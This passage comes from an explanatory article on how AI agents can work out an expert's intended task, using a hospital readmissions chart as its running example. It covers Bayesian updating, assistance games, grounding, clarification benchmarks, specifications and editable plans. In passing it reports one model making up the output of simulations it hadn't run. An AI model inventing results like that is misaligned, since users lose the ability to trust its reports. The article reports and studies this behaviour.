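| Count all returns | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 / 0.41 ≈ 0.34 |
| Exclude planned returns | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.41 | 1.00 |

"Exclude planned returns" is now the better guess, but there is still about one chance in three that the original reading was right and that quietly changing the rule would be a mistake. Whether the agent should ask first depends on how much harm the mistake would do compared with the inconvenience of a question.

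The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is 4.5 to 1 here. Suppose the epidemiologist had said that the chemotherapy patients don't belong in the count. Fewer people would choose those exact words, so the likelihood under "exclude planned returns" might be 0.5. But hardly anyone who wanted all returns would say it, so the other likelihood might be 0.01. The ratio is now 50 to 1, and the posterior for "exclude planned returns" rises to about 0.96. Vague feedback is weak evidence because people who want different things could all have given it.

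Whether language models update like this depends on how much work they can do before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared several models with exact Bayesian calculations in a game of twenty questions and in an invented world of proteins. Without a reasoning step, the models gave the right answer a final probability over 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. With reasoning, they came close to the exact result in the simpler protein tasks. In harder tasks with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro made up the output of simulations it hadn't run, but it matched the ideal reasoner once it could run code.

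The protein tasks supplied the possible answers, the priors and the rules for calculating the likelihoods. An agent interpreting an epidemiologist's complaint has to come up with these itself, so it can do the arithmetic perfectly and still be wrong because it misjudged how likely the epidemiologist was to complain.

### Treating the goal as unknown

Some research on robots builds this uncertainty into the definition of the problem. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share one payoff. The payoff depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each set of preferences the human might have, and updates those probabilities as it watches the human act. Since both players want the same result, the robot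 benefits from learning those preferences and the human benefits from teaching them.

Teaching a robot can mean choosing an action that would be slightly worse if the human were working alone. In one of their examples, a human can make two items, and then a robot can make either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to this human and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot with no idea of the human's tastes would take the two paperclips as a sign of a real preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human gives up 0.02 by making one of each, the robot infers that they like both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 paperclips.

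An epidemiologist can do much the same by mentioning chemotherapy in March, when there is only one chemotherapy patient. This hardly affects March's chart, but it gives the agent a rule for April.

The robot's conclusion should also depend on how the human tends to behave. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round (2026)*, which analyzes a recent version of these games, makes explicit that the robot's update depends on the human's whole strategy as well as on the action it has just seen. The 0.2 and 0.9 in the readmissions example are guesses about how this epidemiologist talks. If the epidemiologist says that every chart looks too high, the agent learns very little from the complaint.

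Assistance games assume that the human knows what they want, but an epidemiologist who has never thought about transfers has no settled preference about them for the agent to discover.

### When the right reading is not on the list

The main objection to this approach is that the agent can only choose among the possibilities it has considered. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table. The robot's model of what people care about doesn't include distance from the table. A standard update finds the available explanation that best fits the push, even if none of them is right. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes how the robot then changes its objective in ways the person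 never intended.

Suppose the epidemiologist wants to know how many patients came back, so that someone who returns three times counts once. The agent has considered only the other two readings, and their probabilities must add up to 1, so it still gives "exclude planned returns" a probability of 0.66. If the agent keeps its old rule for May's chart and the epidemiologist makes the same complaint, that probability rises to about 0.90, and the extra feedback has made the agent more confident in a wrong reading.

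Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot also estimate how well its best explanation fits. They assume that people usually, but not always, act in line with their preferences, and they use a number, β, to represent how closely people do so. If a push makes little sense under every explanation, the robot lowers its estimate of β and learns less from the push. They tested a version of this with human participants, using a robot arm that learned from physical corrections.

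They acknowledge that this won't always work, because a wrong explanation can fit well enough to be accepted. The epidemiologist's complaint is an example. The agent gave it a probability of 0.41 in advance, so it doesn't look strange.

Another remedy is to let the list of possible goals grow. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends assistance games so that the goals are plain-language sentences, which a language model can add, remove and rank as the conversation goes on. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, with most results judged by language models, at least one version of the method matched or outperformed agents that relied on the conversation or a summary of it.

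A smaller test shows that coming up with candidate answers is harder than choosing among them. Ma and colleagues gave a model 30 multiple-choice questions and had it choose among 20 candidate answers that always included the right one. The model compared the candidates in pairs and got every question right. When a model had to come up with the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33.3%, slightly below the 36.7% that a model got by answering directly.

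The agent in the readmissions case has the same difficulty. If it thought of counting patients instead of returns, it could check how many of April's returns belonged to the same few people. But nothing in "the count looks too high" suggests that it should.

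## Asking and confirming before the work is done

An agent that has never thought of counting patients instead of returns can still ask what the count is for. If the epidemiologist says they want to know how many people the hospital sends home too early, the agent has a reason to count each person once. Asking can therefore reveal an interpretation the agent had missed, before anyone relies on the chart.

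People constantly ask each other such questions. Psychologists study them as part of grounding, which means establishing that a listener has understood something well enough for both people to go on. Their common ground is what they then both know and know that they share.

### How two people settle on "the ice skater"

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated the two students in each pair on opposite sides of a screen and gave them identical sets of 12 cards showing abstract figures made from Tangram pieces. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and described them so that the other, the matcher, could put theirs in the same order. Each of the eight pairs did this six times, with the same figures in a new order each time.

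One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the fourth round called it just "the ice skater". Across all pairs, directors averaged 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. Matchers asked for more description in 36% of placements at first and in 3% at the end. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation*, describe a pair that went from 54 words to 4, and say that many other studies have replicated the pattern. The figures never changed, though, so the pairs had only learned to name familiar cases quickly, and agreeing on new ones is harder.

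In this account, the speaker begins a reference by presenting a description. The listener can accept it by saying "okay" or by going on. Otherwise the two rework it. The speaker may correct a slip, either of them may add detail, or the listener may propose a different description. One director struggled to describe a figure that seemed to be carrying an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left. The director agreed and used the matcher's phrase in the next round.

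An agent can sometimes describe a task better than the expert, even though it started out knowing less. For example, an agent that has read a hospital's files might propose "unplanned returns, counted from discharge", a description that an epidemiologist hadn't thought to write but would recognize at once.

### How much understanding is enough

Understanding is never perfect, so people need a standard for when to move on. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this standard the grounding criterion. It is met when both sides believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes. The standard rises when details matter. For example, when British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it back more than 70% of the time.

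Clark and Brennan also distinguish hearing the words correctly from understanding what the speaker meant by them. A caller who repeats a phone number shows only that they heard it, which is all they need to do. An agent that replies, "I'll count readmissions within 30 days," has also just repeated the words, but the epidemiologist needs to know how it interpreted them. "I'll exclude planned readmissions and count the 30 days from discharge" would be much better evidence of that, and a plan shown for approval can contain several such statements.

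In conversation, a relevant reply often provides this evidence because it shows how the listener understood the question. If the listener misunderstood, the speaker can make a repair, a turn that corrects a misunderstanding after it has appeared. But an agent often responds to a request by starting work, which doesn't show the epidemiologist how it understood the request. A misunderstanding won't appear until the agent delivers the chart, and it may not appear even then.

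People also try to minimize the total work both sides do, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. A speaker often gives a rough description and lets the listener ask questions, because composing a perfect description would take longer than answering them. The epidemiologist's short request makes sense under this principle, as long as the agent asks about what is missing.

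The most efficient way to divide the work of reaching an understanding depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can interrupt with one word. By letter or email, sorting out a misunderstanding takes at least one more exchange, so writers have reason to take more care before sending. A request that starts an hour of unattended work is more like a letter than a conversation, even when it is typed in a chat window.

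### Who does the asking

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) looked for grounding in logs of people using AI assistants, drawn from WildChat, a public collection, and Microsoft's Bing Chat. For comparison they used MultiWOZ, a set of conversations in which a person played the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labeled each turn with a category such as clarification, follow-up or repair. Three of the researchers labeled 10 conversations from each set by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs reasonably well (an F1 score of 0.75, where 1 is perfect).

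People clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. People also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models, which seek further information rather than clarify what something meant.

The follow-up result is more convincing than the clarification result. Human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the models' low rate may partly reflect the assistant's role. But users there asked only 1.7 times as many follow-ups as the human assistants. They also made repairs in only 3% of their turns, compared with 18% for people talking to a model. These comparisons are rough because the datasets contain somewhat different tasks.

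Early misunderstandings predicted later ones. The chance that a user's turn signaled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a WildChat conversation and 30% right after another such turn. In Bing Chat it rose from 8% to 32%. A difficult task could produce both misunderstandings, so the first may not cause the second.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a model to predict from the request alone what the user would do next. The assistant was supposed to ask a clarifying question if the model predicted that the user would have to correct or clarify something, follow up first if it predicted a follow-up from the user, and otherwise just answer. Seven assistant models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right on 96% of the tasks that needed no question and 2% of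 the rest.

These scores are dated, since the newest of the seven models is from early 2025. The answer key is also debatable. The predictor used to select its requests did only modestly better than chance (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), although the researchers kept only the requests it had predicted correctly and most confidently. One request labelled as needing clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", but many people would rather have an answer. Still, a small Llama model that could ask questions well but not identify when to ask them scored 54% once a predictor of the same kind supplied the timing and the type of question.

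### How often newer agents ask

Agents in 2026 ask users questions, some far more often than others. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models deliberately incomplete office tasks and a tool for questioning the user.

GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

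*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested newer models that operate a computer for simulated users. On information tasks, where those users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked between them, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and the rest concerned no requirement.

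When a task involved taking an action and the user had requested a review first, the agents checked with the user in 78% of cases, mostly to confirm. They did so in 16% of cases where the user had told them to act. An expert who wants to hear from an agent before it acts should probably say so.

An agent that asks doesn't necessarily wait for the answer. *AM-Bench* (2026), another test with incomplete tasks, counts any explicit request to the user for information or approval, even if the agent carries on without a reply.

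### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that asked about everything would be no help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, which uses a joint puzzle, cite earlier research on what influences grounding. It includes the probability that the two sides don't share some piece of information, the cost of sharing it and the cost of not sharing it. These suggest a simple rule:

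**Ask when p × C > q**

Here p is the probability that the agent's reading is wrong, C is the loss from the error, and q is the loss from asking the question.

Before April's complaint, the agent gave "exclude planned returns" a probability of 0.3, so counting all returns had a 0.3 chance of being wrong. Suppose the epidemiologist would need 60 minutes to notice, explain and recheck a wrong chart, but only 2 minutes to answer a question. Guessing would take an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, so the agent should ask. With these times, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of error is above 2/60, or about 3%.

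By the same rule, the agent should not ask about the color of the trend line. Changing the color takes perhaps half a minute, so even if there is a 0.5 chance that the epidemiologist will dislike it, guessing adds only 0.25 minutes of work on average.

Real cases are rarely this simple. If the epidemiologist is in a meeting, a two-minute question could hold up the work all afternoon, unless the agent works on the parts that don't depend on the answer. And if the hospital changes its discharge policy because of a wrong chart, the error does far more harm than the loss of an hour.

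A bigger problem is that the agent has to estimate p, the chance that its reading is wrong, itself. If it is 98% sure of its reading, it calculates an expected loss of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes. That is less than the 2 minutes a question would take from the epidemiologist, so it doesn't ask. If the real chance of error is 0.3, the expected loss is 18 minutes. An agent that hasn't noticed a second reading won't do the calculation at all.

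The rule also assumes that the answer will settle the matter. If a is the chance that it does, the agent should ask when p × a × C > q. An epidemiologist who has never thought about transfers may have no answer yet. With a at 0.1, asking saves an expected 0.3 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.8 minutes, slightly less than q. The agent might do better to wait until it finds patient C in the data, and then ask whether a move to the sister hospital should count. A concrete case is easier to judge than an abstract rule, which is one reason to ask some questions halfway through.

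People may also answer when they don't know. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and all four attempts failed. The agent could have avoided this by checking the website before asking.

### Training models to ask

Models guess partly because of how developers train them. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *CollabLLM* that common training methods reward each reply on its own. A clarifying question scores badly because it hasn't yet delivered anything.

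Their method rewards a reply for what happens afterward:

1. The model writes a possible reply.
2. A language model playing the user continues the conversation with it for a few turns, and the system samples several such continuations.
3. The system scores each resulting conversation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

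In one case, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, also removed punctuation and common words without asking. The trained model asked about such choices first, and its code passed every test.

The original model solved 11.0% of 200 hard math problems in conversation with a simulated user. Instructing it to ask questions raised this to 12.5%, and the best trained version reached 16.5%. But the training also made the model ask unnecessary questions more often. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but answered 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

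Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a document with one of the three versions. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original and spent 10.4% less time. The version told to ask questions took the longest, and one participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

Software tasks allow a stricter test, because the finished code either passes its tests or doesn't. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information from real bug reports and trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for it before a separate coding agent began. The training rewarded questions that:

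- weren't already answered in the report,
- were specific to that bug,
- had an answer the user could give, and
- concerned the kinds of information that mattered most to success.

A user can share a stack trace when asked, since the error message is on their screen, but few users could say in what order the program's internal components run.

| Condition | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
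| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three of the 250 bugs in the test, so its real advantage is that it asked fewer questions. Only about 37% of those questions had an answer in the complete report. CLARITI also had trouble detecting missing information when that required a deep understanding of the code, so training didn't fully solve the problem of agents failing to detect their own uncertainty.

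When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent's success rate fell to 24.4%, barely higher than when it asked nothing. They conclude that unanswerable questions lower success by cluttering the agent's context. That may be right, but the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too small a change to explain the whole drop. GPT-5 played the user in these tests and could see the complete report, whereas a real user would know less about some things and more about others.

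*CLEAT* (2026) comes closer to applying the rule for when to ask by training an agent to weigh the value of a question. The agent asked a question in response to 85.6% of vague instructions, and it chose correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time across vague and complete instructions. The second figure is more informative, since an agent could score 100% on the first by always asking.

### What questions do to the expert's own checking

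Even a well-chosen question can have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before it answered. Each person saw three answers, two of which broke one of the requirements listed on the screen.

The researchers assembled the answers from paragraphs that language models had generated in advance, and both groups saw the same kinds of errors. In the smart lock task, for instance, the lock had to be in place within a week, but the assistant might ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves and then recommend a lock they could install that took two weeks to arrive.

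| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The questions did help with preferences. People asked for a change for reasons of taste in 11% of cases, down from 19%. People who had answered questions checked less, although their general trust in the assistant was not significantly higher. The experiment can't show whether questions make an assistant more accurate, because Zheng and colleagues fixed the number of errors.

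People who got questions accepted more flawed answers mainly when the error was in a topic the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those answers, and 43% when the error was elsewhere, which is close to the 39% among people who got no questions. The people who were asked may have felt they had already settled that topic with the assistant, or may have seen their own preference in the answer and stopped reading. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The participants also had nothing at stake, and an expert who will have to defend a chart may check it more carefully.

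The result is also a reason for caution about the *CollabLLM* study, in which people rated documents they had just written with the assistant. They could have been more satisfied partly because they checked less.

The epidemiologist may miss an error closely related to something they have just discussed. Suppose the agent asks whether to leave out planned returns, and the epidemiologist says yes. They check the result for chemotherapy patients, find none, and approve a count that still measures time from admission.

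## Showing the expert what the agent has understood

The epidemiologist approved that count because nothing on the screen showed when the 30 days started. The agent could have asked about that too, but only if it had suspected a problem. If the agent shows the rules it is working from, the epidemiologist can spot a wrong rule that the agent doesn't suspect.

Choosing what to show is the hard part. The agent's code contains every rule it applied, but an expert who doesn't program can't check it, and the finished chart shows almost none of those rules. Researchers have mostly looked for something between the two, a shared representation (a plan, specification or diagram) that both the expert and the agent can read and change.

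### The smallest explanation that makes a plan make sense

Research on robot planning offers a precise way to decide what a person needs to be told. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who asks Fetch to carry a block expects it to pick up the block, move, and put the block down. The extra step of tucking in its arm looks wasted unless they know the robot could topple.

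The robot's model contains three facts that the person's model lacks: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. The robot needs to mention only the first. Once the person knows that the robot can't move with its arm out, the robot's plan is also the best one in the person's model.

Chakraborti and colleagues call this process model reconciliation. Their definition has four parts:

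- **Mᴿ** is the robot's model: the starting state, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action.
- **Mᴴ** is the human's approximation of that model.
- **π\*** is the robot's plan, the cheapest one in Mᴿ.
- **M̂** is the human's model after an explanation, which is a set of changes that each bring Mᴴ closer to Mᴿ.

An explanation is complete if C(π\*, M̂) = C\*(M̂). The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the changed model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A program searches for the smallest complete explanation.

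*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes a more general version in which the two sides need to agree only on some property of a decision. In the readmissions task, which has no robot or optimal plan, that property can be the result for March. The epidemiologist assumes that the agent is using the epidemiologist's rule, so they expect it to count patients A and D. The agent counts B and D because it includes planned returns and measures time from admission.

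What the agent would have to explain depends on what it displays. The table also covers monotonic explanations, a stricter kind that stays complete no matter what other differences emerge later.

| What the agent displays | Smallest complete explanation | Smallest monotonic explanation |
|---|---|---|
| March total (2) | Nothing | Planned returns and the clock |
| March list (B and D) | Planned returns and the clock | Planned returns and the clock |
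| List for a month when nobody returned near the 30-day limit | Planned returns | Planned returns |

The March total needs no explanation because the epidemiologist expected two. But if they later learned only that the agent counts planned returns, they would expect three (A, B and D), so a monotonic explanation must include both differences. The last row assumes that the month includes some chemotherapy returns. Neither kind of explanation mentions the clock, because it made no difference that month. An explanation of one result can therefore leave out a rule that matters for the next. An expert who will rely on an agent for months needs to see its rules, including those that haven't caused trouble yet.

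When the person's model and the agent's differ, either may need to change. Fetch is right about its own balance, so the person should adopt its model. In the readmissions case the agent has the wrong rule, so a successful explanation would persuade the epidemiologist to make the same mistake and count from admission. Chakraborti and colleagues mention in passing that the person can accept an explanation or negotiate a change to the robot's model. An expert can treat the differences between the models as a list of things to correct in the agent's.

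People seem to understand explanations of this kind. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) had 27 people play a commander outside a damaged building with an outdated map. A simulated robot inside proposed routes, and the players judged whether each was the best available or merely workable. They could give up a few points to see an explanation, shown as changes to their map, and those who did were usually right. The robot could also avoid the need for an explanation by taking the route the commander expected, but the average cost of those routes was about three times as high (16 against 5.5).

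In those tests, the program had complete information about how the commander's map differed from the robot's. The 2017 paper also assumes that the differences are known. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) rejects this assumption as unrealistic, because a person would have to describe everything they believe. It uses a language model to predict the differences instead. That should help with common misunderstandings, but an agent that has never considered a second meaning of "readmission" won't predict that the epidemiologist is using it.

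### When the expert doesn't know what the agent has learned

An agent can have the right rule and still waste an expert's time if the expert doesn't know the agent has it. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) describes a family teaching a robot to set the table. On Monday, one person teaches it where the utensils go, and on Thursday, another corrects the position of the mug. Then the first person teaches it about the mug again. The paper calls the difference between what a learner knows and what its teacher thinks it knows teacher-model drift.

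They measure drift in bits, where one bit means halving the number of possibilities. Suppose the epidemiologist's request leaves three yes-or-no choices open, which makes eight possible rules, and that the agent considers all eight equally likely. A colleague then settles two of the choices while the epidemiologist is away. The drift is log₂ of the number of rules the epidemiologist thinks are still open divided by the number that really are:

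| Event | Rules still open | Rules the epidemiologist thinks are open | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 8 | 0 bits |
| A colleague teaches the agent to exclude planned returns and count from discharge | 2 | 8 | 2 bits |
| The epidemiologist teaches it to exclude planned returns | 2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| The agent mentions that it counts from discharge | 2 | 2 | 0 bits |

The epidemiologist's lesson teaches the agent nothing, though it does bring their own picture up to date. The agent's remark has the same effect without using up a lesson. (Mirenzi and Admoni work with a continuous range of possible rules, and the arithmetic is exact only if each lesson rules some of them out for certain.)

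The learner's most useful remark is the one that corrects the largest part of the teacher's outdated picture of the learner. To find that remark, the learner needs an estimate of what the teacher believes about it, which psychologists call second-order theory of mind, or ToM-2. The learner could more simply state its average belief, but the teacher may already know most of that.

In simulations with four teachers taking turns, a learner that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature to learn a preference well. With teachers who had a perfect picture of the learner, it needed 0.8, because the teachers knew the preference and could choose more informative examples. When the teachers' picture drifted from what the learner actually believed, the number rose to 1.1, and ToM-2 statements brought it down to about 0.95. Statements of the average belief helped with 10 features but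 not with 20 or more.

The results with people were weaker. In the human study, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. The robot ended up closer to the correct arrangement with ToM-2 statements than with no statements or average ones, but both effects were small, and the co-teacher also contributed to the outcome. On a measure of what participants achieved in their own turns, ToM-2 statements were better than no statements but not significantly better than average ones. The study therefore provides some evidence that a learner should report what it has picked up from others, but little evidence that it needs to tailor the report to each teacher.

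### Putting a specification between the request and the result

If an expert wants to see all the rules at once, the agent can write a specification before it writes any code. Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*. They collected 405 questions, such as what would happen to a bank's customer losses if complaints fell by half, and recorded what a correct analysis of each would involve.

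First they had three models turn a sample of the questions directly into interactive charts with sliders. Depending on the model, 17% to 45% of the resulting programs failed to run. Of those that ran, 35.5% to 81.9% got at least one part of the question wrong, and users could not see these errors without reading the code.

In one case, the question was how much two kinds of advertising had to grow for sales to pass $950,000. The interface that GPT-5 wrote reported that this was impossible because sales could reach only $933,027. It looked complete, with working sliders and a colored map of predicted sales. But the code had tested only small increases in advertising and trained its prediction on weeks that the question excluded. An analysis that fixed both problems predicted sales of $1,253,612.

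Gathani and colleagues then had models fill in a specification with named fields, such as which data to include, what to change and what limits to respect. A conventional program turned the specification into a chart, always in the same way. For the readmissions task, a specification might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Count | Returns |
| Window | 30 days |
| Clock starts at | Admission |
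| Planned returns | Included |
| Transfers | Same stay |

An epidemiologist could find both errors here without reading any code. One who had never thought about transfers would at least see a choice to make. The list can still leave something out, because it has only the fields its designers thought of. Gathani and colleagues had to extend their own format when a question about customers with "higher" salaries didn't fit. If the list had no "Count" field, an epidemiologist who wanted to count patients instead of returns would see nothing wrong.

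Of the 1,215 specifications the models wrote, 52.42% were correct after people had fixed any mistakes about the type of analysis each question called for. Of the 578 faulty ones, 520 would still have produced a plausible chart. Human reviewers then identified the kind of error in each faulty specification, and the model that had written it tried again with instructions and examples for that kind of error. This raised the share of correct specifications to 80.42% without making the models much better at understanding questions, although some repairs broke a neighboring field.

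That improvement depended on people who knew the right answer. Models asked to judge whether a specification contained an error were right only 64% of the time. Gathani and colleagues plausibly argue that errors in code would be much harder to repair, but they didn't give reviewers the same chance to name the errors in the directly generated programs. They also haven't tested whether ordinary users can read and correct the specifications.

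Even careful readers can disagree about what a question means. The two people who wrote the answer key initially differed on 179 of the 405 questions, and discussion settled nearly all of these differences. A specification gives an expert and an agent something definite to discuss when they interpret a question differently.

### Stopping at each step

A specification shows the rules before the work starts, but some choices come up only along the way. Pista, the spreadsheet agent that Sabouri and colleagues built, pauses so that the user can check these as they arise. It works like this:

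1. The agent lists the actions it plans to take and the decisions the user may care about, such as how to treat missing values. The user can edit the list.
2. It carries out one step, then stops. A step ends whenever the agent changes data or a formula, or makes a choice that affects later steps.
3. It explains the step and displays the formula, the cells the formula reads and the cells it fills.
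4. The user continues, asks a question or requests a change to that step alone.
5. If the change affects later steps, the agent redoes them on a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

A formula that fills 500 cells appears once, with an explanation, so the user doesn't have to inspect 500 highlighted numbers.

Sixteen people used Pista for one task and a version without these features for another. With Pista, they found slightly more problems per session (2.12 against 1.75) and wrote much shorter prompts (about 13 words against 28). They also wrote fewer prompts with Pista, averaging either 3.18 or 2.19 (the paper gives both figures) against 4.00 with the other version. After using Pista, they gave fuller explanations when asked what the agent had done, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result.

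But the spreadsheets were hardly better, meeting 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% without it. Participants trusted Pista more, and one felt less need to check its work thoroughly, although nearly half the requirements were unmet. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that taking part in each step helps people trust an agent to the right degree, but this result looks more like the experiment in which people who had answered an assistant's questions checked its answers less.

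The gulf of envisioning comes back at every step where the user wants to change something. Pista made it easy to find where a correction belonged, but users still had to work out how to phrase it. Sabouri and colleagues draw this from their observations and didn't measure it separately. In the readmissions case, the same problem arises when the epidemiologist reaches the step that counts days from admission and types "use the discharge date". For a patient who moved to the sister hospital, the records contain two discharge dates. The epidemiologist means the day the patient finally went home, but the agent may use the day they left the first building.

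### Plans that both sides can edit

Most agents with a shared representation use a plan written in ordinary language. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that users had little control over an agent's plan after their first prompt and often felt trapped when the agent took a poor approach, which explains part of the appeal of a written plan.

Microsoft's Magentic-UI lets users revise a plan before and during the work. It lists the planned steps, then records each action under its step with a link to a screenshot (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Cocoa, another research system, also lets users assign each step to themselves or to the agent. Participants in the *Magentic-UI* (2025) study liked planning with the agent because plans can be subjective and hard to predict. They also wanted to keep revising the plan during the work, since neither they nor the agent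 was likely to foresee every decision.

People may not edit these plans much, even when they like being able to. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a planning mode for an Excel agent and compared it with a version that started work at once. The planning agent asked questions, then presented a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps. Of the 24 participants, 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, but only 2 edited them in the plan itself. Only 10 changed the first plan in any way, including through the chat.

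In planning mode, participants stated about nine requirements each on average, around four in answer to a question and fewer than one after seeing the plan. They made fewer changes once the spreadsheet existed than with the other version, and they preferred planning mode on most measures, but the spreadsheets from the two versions were similar. The tasks, such as making a personal budget or choosing a film, had no wrong answers for a plan to reveal. An expert with a strict definition in mind might find more to change in a plan.

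Some users do read plans closely. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), the plan was a diagram of connected steps, and 10 of 13 participants went through it step by step and tidied it before running anything. Editing the diagram by hand gave them the most control but took the most effort. One participant said asking the system to replan everything was like "rolling a dice".

The layout also matters. An early user of *Plover* (2026), an agent that operates graphical interfaces, disliked having to click an icon repeatedly to read the full steps. Another found that the record of the agent's actions resembled a programmer's debugging log.

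In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) tried to direct the reader's attention to the parts of a plan most likely to be wrong. Their system, for programming agents, has the agent list its assumptions, mark which ones it found evidence for, and name the sources it couldn't reach. The agent must also explain its unusual choices and list the alternatives it rejected. Technical detail stays hidden until someone opens it.

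This addresses a problem from their interviews with 10 software practitioners, one of whom described a plan that looked fine but overlooked a network restriction recorded deep in another team's wiki. In the readmissions case, the agent might note that it assumed "planned" means the same thing at both hospitals and that it had no access to the sister hospital's coding manual. The epidemiologist might well know the answer but would have had no reason to mention it.

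Sixteen developers used WAYPOINT for one task and the planning mode of Claude Code or Codex for another. With WAYPOINT, more of their changes were about what the software should do and how to test it, and fewer were about how the plan was presented. They also felt more in control, but reviewing took longer.

### When the expert's knowledge is about causes

A plan or specification can record that planned returns don't count, but it has no obvious place for the epidemiologist's belief that patients come back because the hospital sends them home too early. *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking* (Jain and Khurana, 2026) proposes that an expert and an agent should build and revise a shared account of what causes what and which goals matter.

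In one imagined example, an agent called Lev assists a physics teacher whose student keeps getting Newton's third law wrong. An ordinary assistant would suggest a worksheet. Lev notices that the student's diagrams are right and only the verbal explanations are wrong, so it suggests that the trouble may be with the wording. Lev and the teacher test this together and add the result to a lasting record that both can consult. The record might be a causal diagram in which either can add, remove or question a link.

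In the readmissions case, the agent might notice that many readmitted patients had no follow-up appointment. It could add "no follow-up" to the diagram as a second possible cause, next to "early discharge". The agent and the epidemiologist could then compare readmission rates for patients who went home equally early with and without an appointment. A difference wouldn't prove that appointments prevent readmissions, since sicker patients may be less likely to get one, but it would give the epidemiologist a reason to look further.

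Jain and Khurana sketch what such an agent should aim for:

**J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]**

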